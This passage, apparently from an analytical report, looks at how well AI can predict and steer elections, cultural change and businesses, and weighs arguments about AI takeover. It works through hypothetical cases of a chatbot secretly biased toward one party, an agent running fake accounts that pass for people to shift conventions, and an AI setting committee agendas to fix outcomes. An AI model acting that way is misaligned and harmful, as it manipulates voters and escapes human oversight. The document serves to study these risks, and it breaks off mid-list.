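All these AI experiments used paid volunteers. In the American, Canadian and Polish ones, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) says it is unclear whether the effects would occur in real politics. Most voters would not spend 15 minutes arguing about policy with an AI, and both teams led by Hackenburg think that getting people's attention may be the main obstacle.

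Campaigns began to test this in the 2026 midterms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the Democratic firm Vector Political sent over 3 million text messages, which led to more than 35,000 conversations between voters and AI agents, or about one for every 86 texts. No study yet seems to have measured how many votes such conversations changed, but the experiments suggest an upper limit. If every conversation was with a supporter of the other side and worked as well as the American ones in Lin and colleagues' study, 1,400 people would have switched. If a third of them still held their new preference after a month, about 470 would remain. Each switch moves the margin by two votes, so the total change would be about 930 votes, spread over all the races the firm worked on.

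To move the margin by one point in a state with 5 million voters, a campaign would need 25,000 voters to switch sides and not switch back. On the same assumptions, it would have to hold almost 1.9 million conversations and send about 160 million texts, or 32 for every voter.

The Mississippi Senate race would have been much easier to change. Hyde-Smith needed to win over 2,806 of Colom's voters. Doing that in the last few days, so that the effect did not fade before the vote, would have taken about 70,000 conversations, twice as many as Vector Political held in all its races. That many is possible, but people could end these conversations at any moment, so they would probably change fewer votes than the same number of conversations that people were paid to have.

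A chatbot that people already consult doesn't have to compete for their attention in the same way. NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users, or about a fifth of all adults, search for information with them.

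Suppose a fifth of the voters in a state with 5 million voters discussed their ballots with the same chatbot just before the election, and its developer had secretly designed it to favour one side. If half of these million people supported the other side and one in 25 of them switched, the margin would move by 40,000 votes, or 0.8 points. In a tied race with the spread of results assumed earlier, this would raise the favoured side's chance of winning from 50% to about 60%. This estimate is on the high side, because people use several competing chatbots and don't all ask them about politics. A hidden bias would probably also persuade fewer people than an open argument. But the developer would not need to send any texts or know which voters would switch.

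A chatbot can also cause people to lose their votes without changing their opinions, as the butterfly ballot did. In October 2026, Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit group, put voters' questions to seven widely used chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, such as a registration deadline that was too late. Anthropic objected that some of its safeguards might not have been active on the technical connection the testers used, but the testers said that the public version of its chatbot had given similar results.

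Nobody has suggested that these errors were deliberate, and they probably affected both sides. An AI system that gave wrong deadlines only to supporters of one party could do more damage. Outsiders can test for this by asking the same question many times while posing as different voters, but they might miss a bias that appears only after a long conversation.

Real campaigns also have opponents, whereas in the experiments nobody argued for the other side. If both parties have equally good AI models and reach the same number of people, most of the effects will probably cancel. An agent would gain much more from having AI models that its rivals lacked, or from controlling the models that both sides used. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company whose models both parties rely on could tilt a contest by choosing which positions the models will argue for.

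Their results also don't show what would happen if people talked to the same AI every day. Each conversation's effect might fade as before, or repetition might sustain it. The persuaders in their experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, so an AI model that is more persuasive than a stranger might still be less persuasive than a friend.

### Power over the order of votes

An agent can sometimes decide the result of a vote without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a committee of three can pay for a school, a road or a park. Ann prefers the school, then the road, then the park. Ben prefers the road, then the park, then the school. Cal prefers the park, then the school, then the road. In votes between two options, the school beats the road, the road beats the park, and the park beats the school, each time by two to one. No option beats both of the others.

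Whoever decides the order of the votes can therefore choose the winner, even without having a vote. To get the school, the chair first has the committee vote between the road and the park. The road wins and then loses to the school. To get the road, she starts with the park against the school, and to get the park, she starts with the school against the road.

In 1976 the American political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that the power to choose which policies are put to a vote, and in what order, can be almost unlimited. He considered policies that differ in at least two respects, such as spending on defence and spending on health, and voters who each prefer the policy closer to their own ideal. Unless the voters' ideals balance around a single point, which is very unlikely, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

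A simpler example with money works similarly. Ann, Ben and Cal start with £30 each. Ann makes all the proposals, and each person votes for any proposal that gives them more than they have now.

| Proposal | Ann | Ben | Cal | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | £30 | £30 | £30 | – |
| First | £45 | £45 | £0 | Ann and Ben |
| Second | £60 | £0 | £30 | Ann and Cal |
| Third | £89 | £1 | £0 | Ann and Ben |

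Ann ends up with £89 of the £90 after three majority votes, and Ben supported her in two of them. If he had foreseen the third proposal, he would have rejected the first. Ann also needs the sole right to make proposals and to stop when she likes. Otherwise Ben and Cal could combine at the end and take £45 each.

This kind of power works much better in committees than in mass elections. To use it, an agent needs a series of votes, control over what people vote on, and fairly exact knowledge of what each voter wants. In a national election, people usually vote once, choosing from a list that many parties have drawn up, and may not vote again for years. On a board or a parliamentary committee, a dozen people may vote several times in an afternoon, and an agent that had read their messages might know each member's preferences better than the other members did. An AI system whose only job was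 to draft the agenda could then have more influence over the decision than any member.

Committee members can protect themselves against whoever sets the order of votes by agreeing on a deal beforehand, insisting on proposing their own amendments or fixing the order by a standing rule. The power to set the order also disappears when members disagree about only one thing, such as how much to spend. If three members want to spend £10 million, £20 million and £50 million, and each prefers the amount closest to their own, £20 million beats every other figure in a majority vote. As long as it is among the options, it wins whatever the order of votes.

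## Cultural change

People pick up songs, words and ideas of what is shameful mostly by copying one another, and cultural evolution is change over time in what they copy. Unlike an election, it has no set date or official result, so whether anyone can predict it depends heavily on the question being asked.

A record company wants to know which item will succeed, such as which of this month's songs will be a hit. A linguist may ask how a trait will change over time, such as whether Americans will say "sneaked" or "snuck" in fifty years. A historian may ask which broad forms recur, such as whether large societies nearly always have full-time officials. The historian's question may have a reliable answer even if the record company's does not.

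### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

A song is released only once, so its success alone can't show whether it was bound to be a hit. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by having the same songs compete several times. Their website, Music Lab, drew 14,341 participants, mostly young Americans, who could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. One participant in five saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where participants could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world.

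They ran the experiment twice with different people. In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw the songs listed from most to least downloaded, which made the download counts much more influential. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report that people had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song in the first experiment and almost a 50% chance in the second. For a song of middling popularity, the chance was about 7% in the first and 5% in the second.

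Seeing the counts made success more unequal. The researchers measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets them all. In the second experiment, the coefficient was 0.19 among people who chose independently and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the eight worlds.

Different songs also won in different worlds. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among people who chose independently. It came first in one world and 40th in another, according to one of the researchers, quoted in the blog post *Popularity Is Random*. Quality still mattered, if quality means a song's popularity among people who could not see the counts. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. It was easier to predict which songs would fail than which would succeed.

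A forecaster could have predicted a song's average rank well. Its average across the eight worlds of the first experiment had a correlation of 0.93 with its average in the second. But a record company releases a song in only one world, and the average predicts its rank there only roughly.

A song's success also depended on the audience. In a third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants, the correlation between the songs' ranks and their average ranks in the second experiment fell to 0.52. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. These participants each listened to twice as many songs as the earlier ones had, and the results seemed to vary less between worlds. Salganik and Watts suspect that good songs were less likely to go unnoticed.

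Social influence limits prediction for anyone who knows only the songs and the general audience, as record companies do. The limit resembles the one in the Twitter study, where facts about a post were little help in predicting how far it would spread. Salganik and colleagues go too far in concluding that the limit holds however much skill or information a forecaster has. Different people visited each world, though they were similar on average, and an agent that knew the tastes of the first fifty visitors might have foreseen some of the differences between the worlds.

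Researchers at the MIT Media Laboratory later analyzed the same data, MIT News reports. They found that the chance that someone who listened to a song would download it was a sign of quality that was consistent across the worlds. In the second experiment, people downloaded 40% of the songs they played when they could see the counts and 38% when they couldn't. The counts therefore worked mainly by changing which songs people tried. Whoever decides the order of a playlist can influence what becomes popular even if every listener judges the songs for herself.

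### How long a false ranking lasts

If people favor songs that are already popular, someone might create a hit by faking its popularity. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested this with 12,207 new participants. They let a true ranking develop, then inverted it in some worlds, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real. But the very best songs climbed back up the ranking over time, and people in the deceived worlds downloaded fewer songs overall.

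The recovery might have gone further if the experiment had lasted longer. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed the Music Lab data and found that popularity was still moving towards quality when the trials ended. He then ran an experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the better option eventually took a stable lead in every trial.

His explanation is that an inferior option keeps its lead only if people choose it at least as often as the people before them did. Suppose 15% of people would choose option A without knowing what others chose, but 95% of the first group happen to choose it. If people compromise between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of the next group choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. If the groups are the same size, A's total share falls to 75%, so 45% of the third group choose it, and A's total share keeps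 falling.

Correction of this kind is slow. In this example, B overtakes A in the total only after the seventh group, and each further halving of A's excess takes about four times as many people. An agent that needed success only in the first week could therefore achieve its aim with a false ranking long before the crowd corrected it.

Van de Rijt limits his claim to cases where people can still find the unpopular option, where popularity doesn't make an option more useful, and where nobody punishes dissent. Many cultural choices don't meet these conditions. Shops stop stocking books that don't sell, a language is more useful when more people speak it, and some governments imprison dissenters. An early lead may last indefinitely in such cases.

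### Opinions that could have gone to either party

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) ran a parallel-worlds experiment on political opinions in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. They chose 20 statements on unfamiliar issues about which people had few settled views, such as whether to ban cryptocurrencies, and asked 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed. In eight of the ten worlds, a red or blue font showed which party had so far been more likely to agree.

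The colours more than doubled the gap between the parties. But on 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. In one world, most Democrats supported a statement about students' character and most Republicans opposed it, while in four others the sides were reversed. Someone who saw only one of these worlds might have attributed each party's positions to its deepest principles.

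The first ten people to answer made up only about 4% of a world but had a large influence. The gap between the parties among these ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later. The gap in the worlds without colours was a weaker predictor, with a correlation that Macy and colleagues give as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

In a second version, 2,310 people first had to explain their party's position and could win $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree. This drew their attention to the statements themselves, and the pattern reversed. The correlation was 0.69 for the worlds without colours and 0.42 for the first ten people. Early answers seem to matter most when people have little else to base their answers on.

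Unlike van de Rijt, Macy and colleagues found no sign that the worlds were converging. This may be because their participants saw only which party was ahead, so a narrow lead looked the same as a huge one and a few dissenters didn't weaken the signal. Macy and colleagues consider this realistic, because people often know which party supports a policy without knowing by how much.

An agent that supplied the first ten answers could have decided much of what followed without predicting what would have happened otherwise. Outside a laboratory, it would have to act early on an issue that nobody yet thought important, or on every issue that might become important. It would also compete with party leaders and journalists, who try to do the same.

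### Change without a reason

Some cultural change may result only from chance in who copies whom. Suppose parents name their babies by copying another parent at random, except that very occasionally one invents a new name. Some names will become common and later fade, even though nobody prefers them. If a name has a 5% share, its chance of eventually replacing all the other existing names is also 5%. A forecaster would know these odds exactly, but could improve on them only by finding out who was going to copy whom.

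Random copying should produce a particular pattern, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. In 2004 Alexander Bentley and colleagues found this pattern in first names, patents and the decoration of ancient pottery. This is weak evidence that people copied these things at random, because other kinds of copying can produce much the same pattern.

A better test follows each item over time. If an item has a 50% share among 10,000 people who all copy at random, its share typically changes by about half a percentage point in each round of copying. If it gains several points in round after round, people probably prefer it. Mitchell Newberry and colleagues applied such a test to English grammar in 2017. For most of the past-tense verbs they examined, they could not rule out chance. The exceptions included the irregular forms "snuck" and "dove", which had gained on "sneaked" and "dived"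 faster than chance would explain, although people often assume that verbs become more regular. Other linguists have since shown that the results of such tests can depend on how researchers group the years.

A slight preference for one cultural item over another makes a great difference if it lasts. The table applies a standard formula from genetics to an item that starts with a 5% share among 10,000 people. The first column shows how much more likely people are to copy the item than an equally common rival.

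| Advantage in copying | Chance of taking over completely | Rounds of copying to grow from 5% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | – |
| 0.01% | 11% | About 59,000 |
| 0.1% | 63% | About 5,900 |
| 1% | More than 99.9% | About 590 |

An agent that could shift everyone's choices by 1% would almost certainly produce the change it wanted eventually, even without knowing what any one person would do. The change would take a year and a half if people copied a word once a day, but longer than recorded history if they chose a baby's name once a generation. The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to shift choices in the opposite direction.

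### Why revolutions come as a surprise

People sometimes copy each other's actions while hiding what they think. The economist Timur Kuran used this to explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone. Many citizens who disliked their government pretended to support it, because opposing it was dangerous. Each had a threshold, the number of others who had to protest before she dared to join. Since people hid their views, neither the governments nor their opponents could tell how close revolt was. Kuran cites a survey taken soon afterwards, in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them.

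*Predictive Analysis for Social Processes I* (Colbaugh and Glass, 2009) gives a simple rule for such cases. At each step, the share of people who act equals the share whose thresholds were reached at the previous step. The table applies this rule to ten people, where a threshold of 3 means that someone joins once three others are protesting. Each later row is the same as the first except that one person's threshold is one higher.

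| Thresholds of the ten people | How many end up protesting |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |

In the last row, the person who would have started the protest now waits for someone else, so no one protests. If everyone answered a survey honestly, it would show an average threshold of 4.5 in the first row and 4.6 in the others.

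One person rarely matters this much in a country of millions, but small differences in the whole population can. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25% of the population. If the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, the protest stops at about 4% of the population, but if it is 13 points, nearly everyone joins. Even a good secret survey might not distinguish these two countries. If the standard deviation is only 8 points, hardly anyone protests, and a forecaster could be confident of that from a rough survey. In threshold models, therefore, only societies close to the tipping point are unpredictable.

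Influence takes the least effort in the same places. In the country where the protest stops at 4%, it would spread to nearly everyone if a single event brought the crowd to 9%. An agent that read private messages might discover this while the government was unaware of it. If the government found out too, it might arrest the first few protesters. Neither could be sure of the result, since thresholds change with the news, and a massacre may frighten some people and enrage others.

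### Forms that keep coming back

The broad features of a society seem more predictable than its songs or revolts. In 2018 Peter Turchin and colleagues used Seshat, a database compiled by historians and archaeologists, to compare 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. They scored each society on nine characteristics, including population, levels of government, writing and money. A single scale of complexity accounted for about three quarters of the variation. Someone who knew only that a society had ten million people could therefore guess much about its other characteristics, even if it had developed with little outside contact.

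Some of this regularity is unsurprising, because the nine characteristics include population, territory and the size of the capital, which naturally increase together. Records of early societies also have many gaps. Another Seshat study, on whether belief in moralising gods came before or after large societies, was retracted from *Nature* in 2021 after critics objected to its treatment of missing data.

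Human psychology is another source of regularity in cultural change. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and others argue that people don't copy ideas exactly, but rebuild them in ways that suit human memory and attention. Ideas then tend to drift towards certain forms, which these researchers call cultural attractors. Michael Kalish and colleagues found a similar drift in a 2007 experiment. One person learned how two quantities were related, and her answers became the lesson for the next person, and so on down a chain. Whatever relation the first person learned, most chains ended with a straight line in which both quantities rose together.

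An agent that knew the attractors could predict which way a story would change as people retold it, without knowing who would tell it to whom. It could also spread an idea more easily if the idea was close to an attractor. An idea far from any attractor would need constant correction, as an unstable system does.

### How many people it takes to change a convention

A convention is a choice that people want to share with others, such as a greeting or the meaning of a word. Van de Rijt's argument for self-correction doesn't apply to conventions, because the popular choice is better for being popular. A determined minority may still be able to replace the popular choice.

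In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues tested whether a committed minority could change a group's convention, using 194 people in ten online groups. Members met in changing pairs and earned money if both gave the same name to a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used a different one. These minorities consistently won over the rest once they reached about a quarter of the group, but failed when they were clearly smaller.

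The participants had no attachment to the names and lost money whenever they disagreed, so the one-quarter threshold is not a general law. People will stop using a particular name for a face more easily than they will give up a religion. A quarter of a large country is also many people, though an agent could start with small communities whose members deal mostly with one another. If it ran many online accounts that passed for people, those accounts could make up a quarter of a small forum.

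Language models can form conventions too. Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) had groups of them play a similar naming game in pairs, and the models settled on shared names without central instruction. Some groups came to favour one name strongly even though the models showed no such preference when tested alone. Committed minorities could overturn the conventions, but the number needed varied widely with the model and the name. Testing one model alone is therefore a poor guide to the conventions that thousands of interacting copies would form.

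### What AI has already changed

Researchers have measured AI's influence most clearly in vocabulary. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) looked for words, such as "delves", that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT appeared. They estimated that researchers had used language models on at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that some of ChatGPT's favourite words also became more common in recorded talks. Some speakers may have been reading out text written by a model, so it is hard to tell how far the words had entered people's own speech.

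AI assistance also makes people's writing more alike. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, people who could get story ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated as better on average but that were more similar to one another. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had Indians and Americans write with AI suggestions, and the Indians' writing moved towards American styles.

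Writing assistants can also shift opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media was good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. These people were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also moved towards it. This differs from the one-to-one persuasion that researchers have tested for elections, because the assistant only suggested the next few words and never argued with anyone.

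A writing assistant with hundreds of millions of users could give a word or an opinion a small, steady advantage, which matters a lot when people otherwise copy one another at random. Nobody has yet shown that such an effect on opinions lasts for years or spreads to people who don't use the assistant.

### Shifting a culture and steering it

These findings show that AI can change a culture, but steering a culture to a chosen end is much harder. OpenAI presumably did not intend to make scientists write "delve" more often. Steering requires feedback control, which works only if the agent can measure what it wants to change. It can measure the frequency of a word every day, but measuring whether people had become more honest would be much harder. If it rewarded signs of honesty, people might learn to produce those signs without becoming more honest.

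Governments have changed some conventions very successfully. Swedes voted heavily against driving on the right in 1955, but in 1967 the government moved all traffic to the right overnight. It controlled the road signs and the law, and once other cars were on the right, no driver had a reason to stay on the left.

Beliefs have been harder to steer, even with force. The Soviet Union campaigned against religion for about seventy years while controlling the schools, newspapers and police. According to surveys collected by Pew Research Center, the share of Russians who called themselves Orthodox Christians rose from 31% in 1991 to 72% in 2008. Some had probably hidden their faith, as Kuran's account would suggest, while others followed a new fashion. Few went to church often, so the campaign may have had a more lasting effect on religious habits than on religious identity.

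A superintelligence would have better measurements than the Soviet government and could speak to each citizen separately. It might notice within days that a message had backfired. But many cultural effects appear only when children grow up, so it would sometimes have to wait twenty years to learn whether a policy had worked. By then, society would have changed for other reasons, including the superintelligence's own inventions.

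### Could AI make values last?

Some writers fear that AI could end this uncertainty by stopping values from changing. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses the danger in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the technical argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent, but they die, and their successors disagree with or misunderstand them. An AI system need not age, and its owners could copy it exactly. If such systems ran the institutions that enforce a set of values, those values might outlast any human dynasty.

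Error correction strengthens the argument. Suppose a stored copy of the system has one chance in a thousand of becoming corrupted in any year. If an institution keeps three copies, compares them every year and replaces any that differs from the other two, it loses the original only when two fail in the same year. If failures are independent, the chance of that is about three in a million each year, and more copies would reduce it further.

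One objection is that preserving a text or a program doesn't settle how to apply it. Judges reading the same constitution disagree about what it requires, and new inventions raise questions that its drafters never considered. Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution could preserve whole minds and consult them about new cases. That would help, but a mind's answer might depend on how someone described the case, and a mind that learned enough to understand a changed world might change its views.

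The assumption that the copies would fail independently is also a large one. They would share the same design faults, so one mistake or one successful attack could corrupt them all. Comparing them would not expose the corruption, because they would still agree.

The values would also need protection from people who didn't share them. Exact copying keeps an institution's own aims fixed, but citizens, rival institutions and other AI systems could still change. Unless the institution was powerful enough to suppress or outlast them, it might preserve its values perfectly while people outside it forgot why those values mattered.

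So far, companies have replaced their AI models every few months and changed the models' behaviour each time. Each new model also learns partly from recent human writing, some of which earlier models helped to produce. This feedback could keep a culture as it is, if models keep repeating people's present habits back to them, or it could amplify small biases with each new model. Researchers could begin to learn which effect is stronger by following the same communities through several generations of models.

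## What limited prediction means for an AI takeover

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems gain control of a society and people can't regain it. Whether a very capable agent could do this despite the limits on prediction depends on how large an advantage it needs, and over whom.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that the limits on prediction would keep an AI system from gaining a decisive advantage. They expect AI to surpass people in many fields, and they accept for the sake of argument that someone will build a system able to carry out plans lasting years. But they doubt that such a system could beat people who have powerful AI tools of their own.

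### People with AI helpers

In Barak and Edelman's terms, a goal is short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits, as engineers can test the design of a bridge before anyone builds it. A goal is long-term if nobody can judge a strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out, such as a plan to maximise a company's value over ten years. Their argument has three premises:

1. Extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer, because beyond some horizon even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule.
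2. People will have AI systems with short-term goals, and these will provide most of the power of AI.
3. These systems will not usually develop long-term goals, because their training rewards each task separately.

An AI system with long-term goals would therefore be competing against people whose own AI systems are excellent engineers, programmers and analysts. Its only special advantage would be in long-range strategy, where intelligence helps least. Barak and Edelman compare two imaginary firms, one with a human chief executive and AI staff and the other run and staffed entirely by AI. They expect the AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over the human one.

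Barak and Edelman note that teams of a person and a chess program used to beat programs playing alone, but that programs are now so strong that the person probably adds nothing. They think business and politics are different because they are too unpredictable for elaborate plans of move and counter-move to work.

Barak and Edelman take part of their evidence from intelligence tests that Swedish men took for the army, scored on a scale where the average is about 5. Doctors averaged 7.4, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 6.7, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2. These chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman infer that long-range decisions depend less on intelligence than medicine does. They argue that if cleverer chief executives did much better, companies that pay so well would hire them.

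Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, replied that the scores may reflect a trade-off with other skills. For example, if a point of intelligence is worth as much to a company as a point of charisma, its board will choose a candidate who scores 6 for intelligence and 8 for charisma over one who scores 9 and 4. An AI system that scored 9 on both would beat either candidate.

In the Swedish data, chief executives of larger companies scored higher, averaging 5.8 in companies with 10 to 24 employees, 6.2 in those with 25 to 249, and 6.7 in the largest. We might expect the opposite if decisions that affect more people over a longer time needed less intelligence. In any case, differences of a point or two between people are weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

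Heninger accepts that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, but he rejects Barak and Edelman's conclusion. People are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. He also points out that good rules of thumb may be hard to find, so a task can require great skill even when detailed prediction is impossible.

Also, a long-term goal doesn't always require a long-range forecast, as Millner and Heyen showed with their model. An agent with a ten-year aim might make thousands of decisions, looking a few days ahead for each, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to be excellent at work on that scale.

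Barak and Edelman's argument therefore depends heavily on people having AI helpers as good as their opponent's, using them quickly enough and being able to trust them. If a firm's AI advisers were copies of the system it was competing against, they might work for the other side. Barak and Edelman suggest that people could extract safe short-term tools from a long-term system, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. People can check a computer program or a bridge, but by Barak and Edelman's definition nobody can check a long-term strategy in advance.

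### What has changed since 2022

Barak and Edelman gave a technical reason to expect AI to stay better at short tasks than at long ones. In reinforcement learning, a system tries various actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Suppose the reward comes only at the end and each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. The system then completes a ten-action task about 60% of the time, but a hundred-action task only about 0.6% of the time, so it has almost no successes to learn from on the longer task.

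Since then, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, especially for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. DeepSeek showed in 2025 that rewards for correct final answers could teach a model to write out long chains of reasoning and check its own work. This works partly because the model has already learned much from human writing and seldom acts at random. If only one action in a thousand led to a dead end, the model would complete a thousand actions without reaching one 37% of the time.

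These rewards still arrive within minutes or hours, as Barak and Edelman expected. Nobody can run a real company for ten years, reset it and try again. A developer can do this with a simulated company, but the model may then learn habits that work only in the simulation.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the system completes half the time. In 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they have kept growing. But most of the tasks involve programming or similar work, with clear goals and no opponent. The tasks that a system could complete 80% of the time were also much shorter.

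METR's horizon also measures how long a piece of work AI systems can do, while the horizon in Barak and Edelman's first premise is how far ahead a strategy's results must be foreseen. A programmer may need a month to write a program that a computer can test in a minute, but a manager who takes a minute to cut a price may have to wait a year to learn whether it was a mistake. Growth in METR's figure shows that AI systems can do longer pieces of work, which makes them more useful to both sides, but it doesn't show that they can foresee the results of a strategy.

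Barak later joined OpenAI, where he has worked on safety. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) he argued that AI safety would not be solved on its own, but he thought humanity could survive a superintelligence with hostile aims.

### Simulated companies

Researchers have begun to test AI models as managers. An early test, *Vending-Bench* (2025), had them run a simulated vending machine. Each task was simple, but the models' performance often got worse over a long run. Three tests from 2026 compare newer models with managers that follow fixed rules.

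*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each of 16 models a simulated software company with a million dollars and no customers. Each model had 500 simulated days to set prices, buy advertising, develop the product and deal with customers whose wishes it could not see directly. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight companies in the same market, so each manager's results depended on its rivals. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models run 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with demand based on a real company's sales records.

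| Test | Best AI model | Its result | Result of the fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million in cash, in the best of three runs | $15.8 million |
| Yan and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Average gain of $117,000 | Average loss of $47,000 |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol | Average of 309,000 yuan in assets | 211,000 yuan |

In each of the three tests, most models did worse than the rules. Only three of the eight models in the shared market beat them, and only one of the five that ran vending machines. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the rules in its software company but better in the shared market, so success in one simulation is a poor guide to success in another. Its results in the software company were also unreliable. The best of its three runs ended with $11.3 million, but the other two went bankrupt after about 190 days.

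The models had one disadvantage in this comparison, because for the software company and the shared market the researchers had tried many versions of the rules in simulation and kept a good one, while the models had to learn as they went.

Barak and Edelman might see these results as confirmation that AI is weak at long-range strategy, but the long horizon doesn't seem to be the only cause of the models' difficulties. When Chen and colleagues cut the simulation to 50 days, none of the models they tested ended with more money than it started with, though 50 days may be too short for any new company to earn back what it spends.

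Many of the mistakes were careless and had nothing to do with unpredictability. In the vending test, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more of a product than the warehouse held, corrected the error, and repeated it five days later. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product when it already had 2,158 in stock and had recently sold none. Chen and colleagues loosely estimate that a perfect manager could have made $2.2 billion with the software company, about 140 times as much as the rules did. If that is even roughly right, the models earned far less than chance would have allowed.

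People have done better than models in at least one such test. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), two experienced finance professionals kept a simulated company alive in every run and scored $152.2 million, compared with $78.8 million for the best of 11 models. The company survived to the end in only 16% of the models' runs. Two people are a very small sample, but both had the same information and tools as the models.

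None of these tests set an AI manager against a person with AI advisers, which is the contest Barak and Edelman describe. The tests also measured profit, not power over others. In the shared market, when GPT-6 Astra ran a company, its rivals earned on average about $50,000 more each than when the fixed rules ran the company. With GPT-5.6 Sol in charge, they earned about $32,000 less.

### Real shops

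AI models have also managed a few real businesses. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop for the company's staff. It lost money at first, partly because customers talked it into selling at a loss. With newer models, better tools and a rule to check prices and delivery times, the shop had far fewer loss-making weeks.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, which did little to help. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the boss tripled refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Anthropic notes that both used the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. Staff kept tricking them. One persuaded Claudius, with no evidence, that a vote had made an employee the chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to step in.

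In April 2026 Andon Labs, which had helped with that project, opened a shop in San Francisco and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 to make it profitable. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 was left after about five months, with sales of around $20,000. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says the shop was down $62,000 after four months, so one of the two publications may have confused the money left with the money lost. Rent alone was $7,500 a month, and many human shopkeepers also lose money in their first months. Luna had not made the shop profitable, but these figures don't establish whether a person would have done better.

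Luna's handling of its staff shows a clearer weakness. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended firing the employee only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how another Andon Labs agent, which runs a café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

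The shops are good evidence about the agents of 2025 and 2026 but weak evidence about a superintelligence. An agent that forgets its own rules and believes whatever customers tell it could not take over a country, but better memory and judgement would fix these faults, and chaos does not prevent improvement in either.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against takeover in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society much as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They think the important question is how much power a system has to change its surroundings, and that people can limit this power even if the system's capabilities keep growing.

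Organisations adopt new technology slowly. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work, which took about 40 years. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep control of their AI systems because badly controlled ones make costly mistakes. They recommend giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it, and making its actions reversible.

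They also think that people are already close to the limit in some tasks, because so much of the remaining error is irreducible. They make two predictions:

- AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams with simple automated tools.
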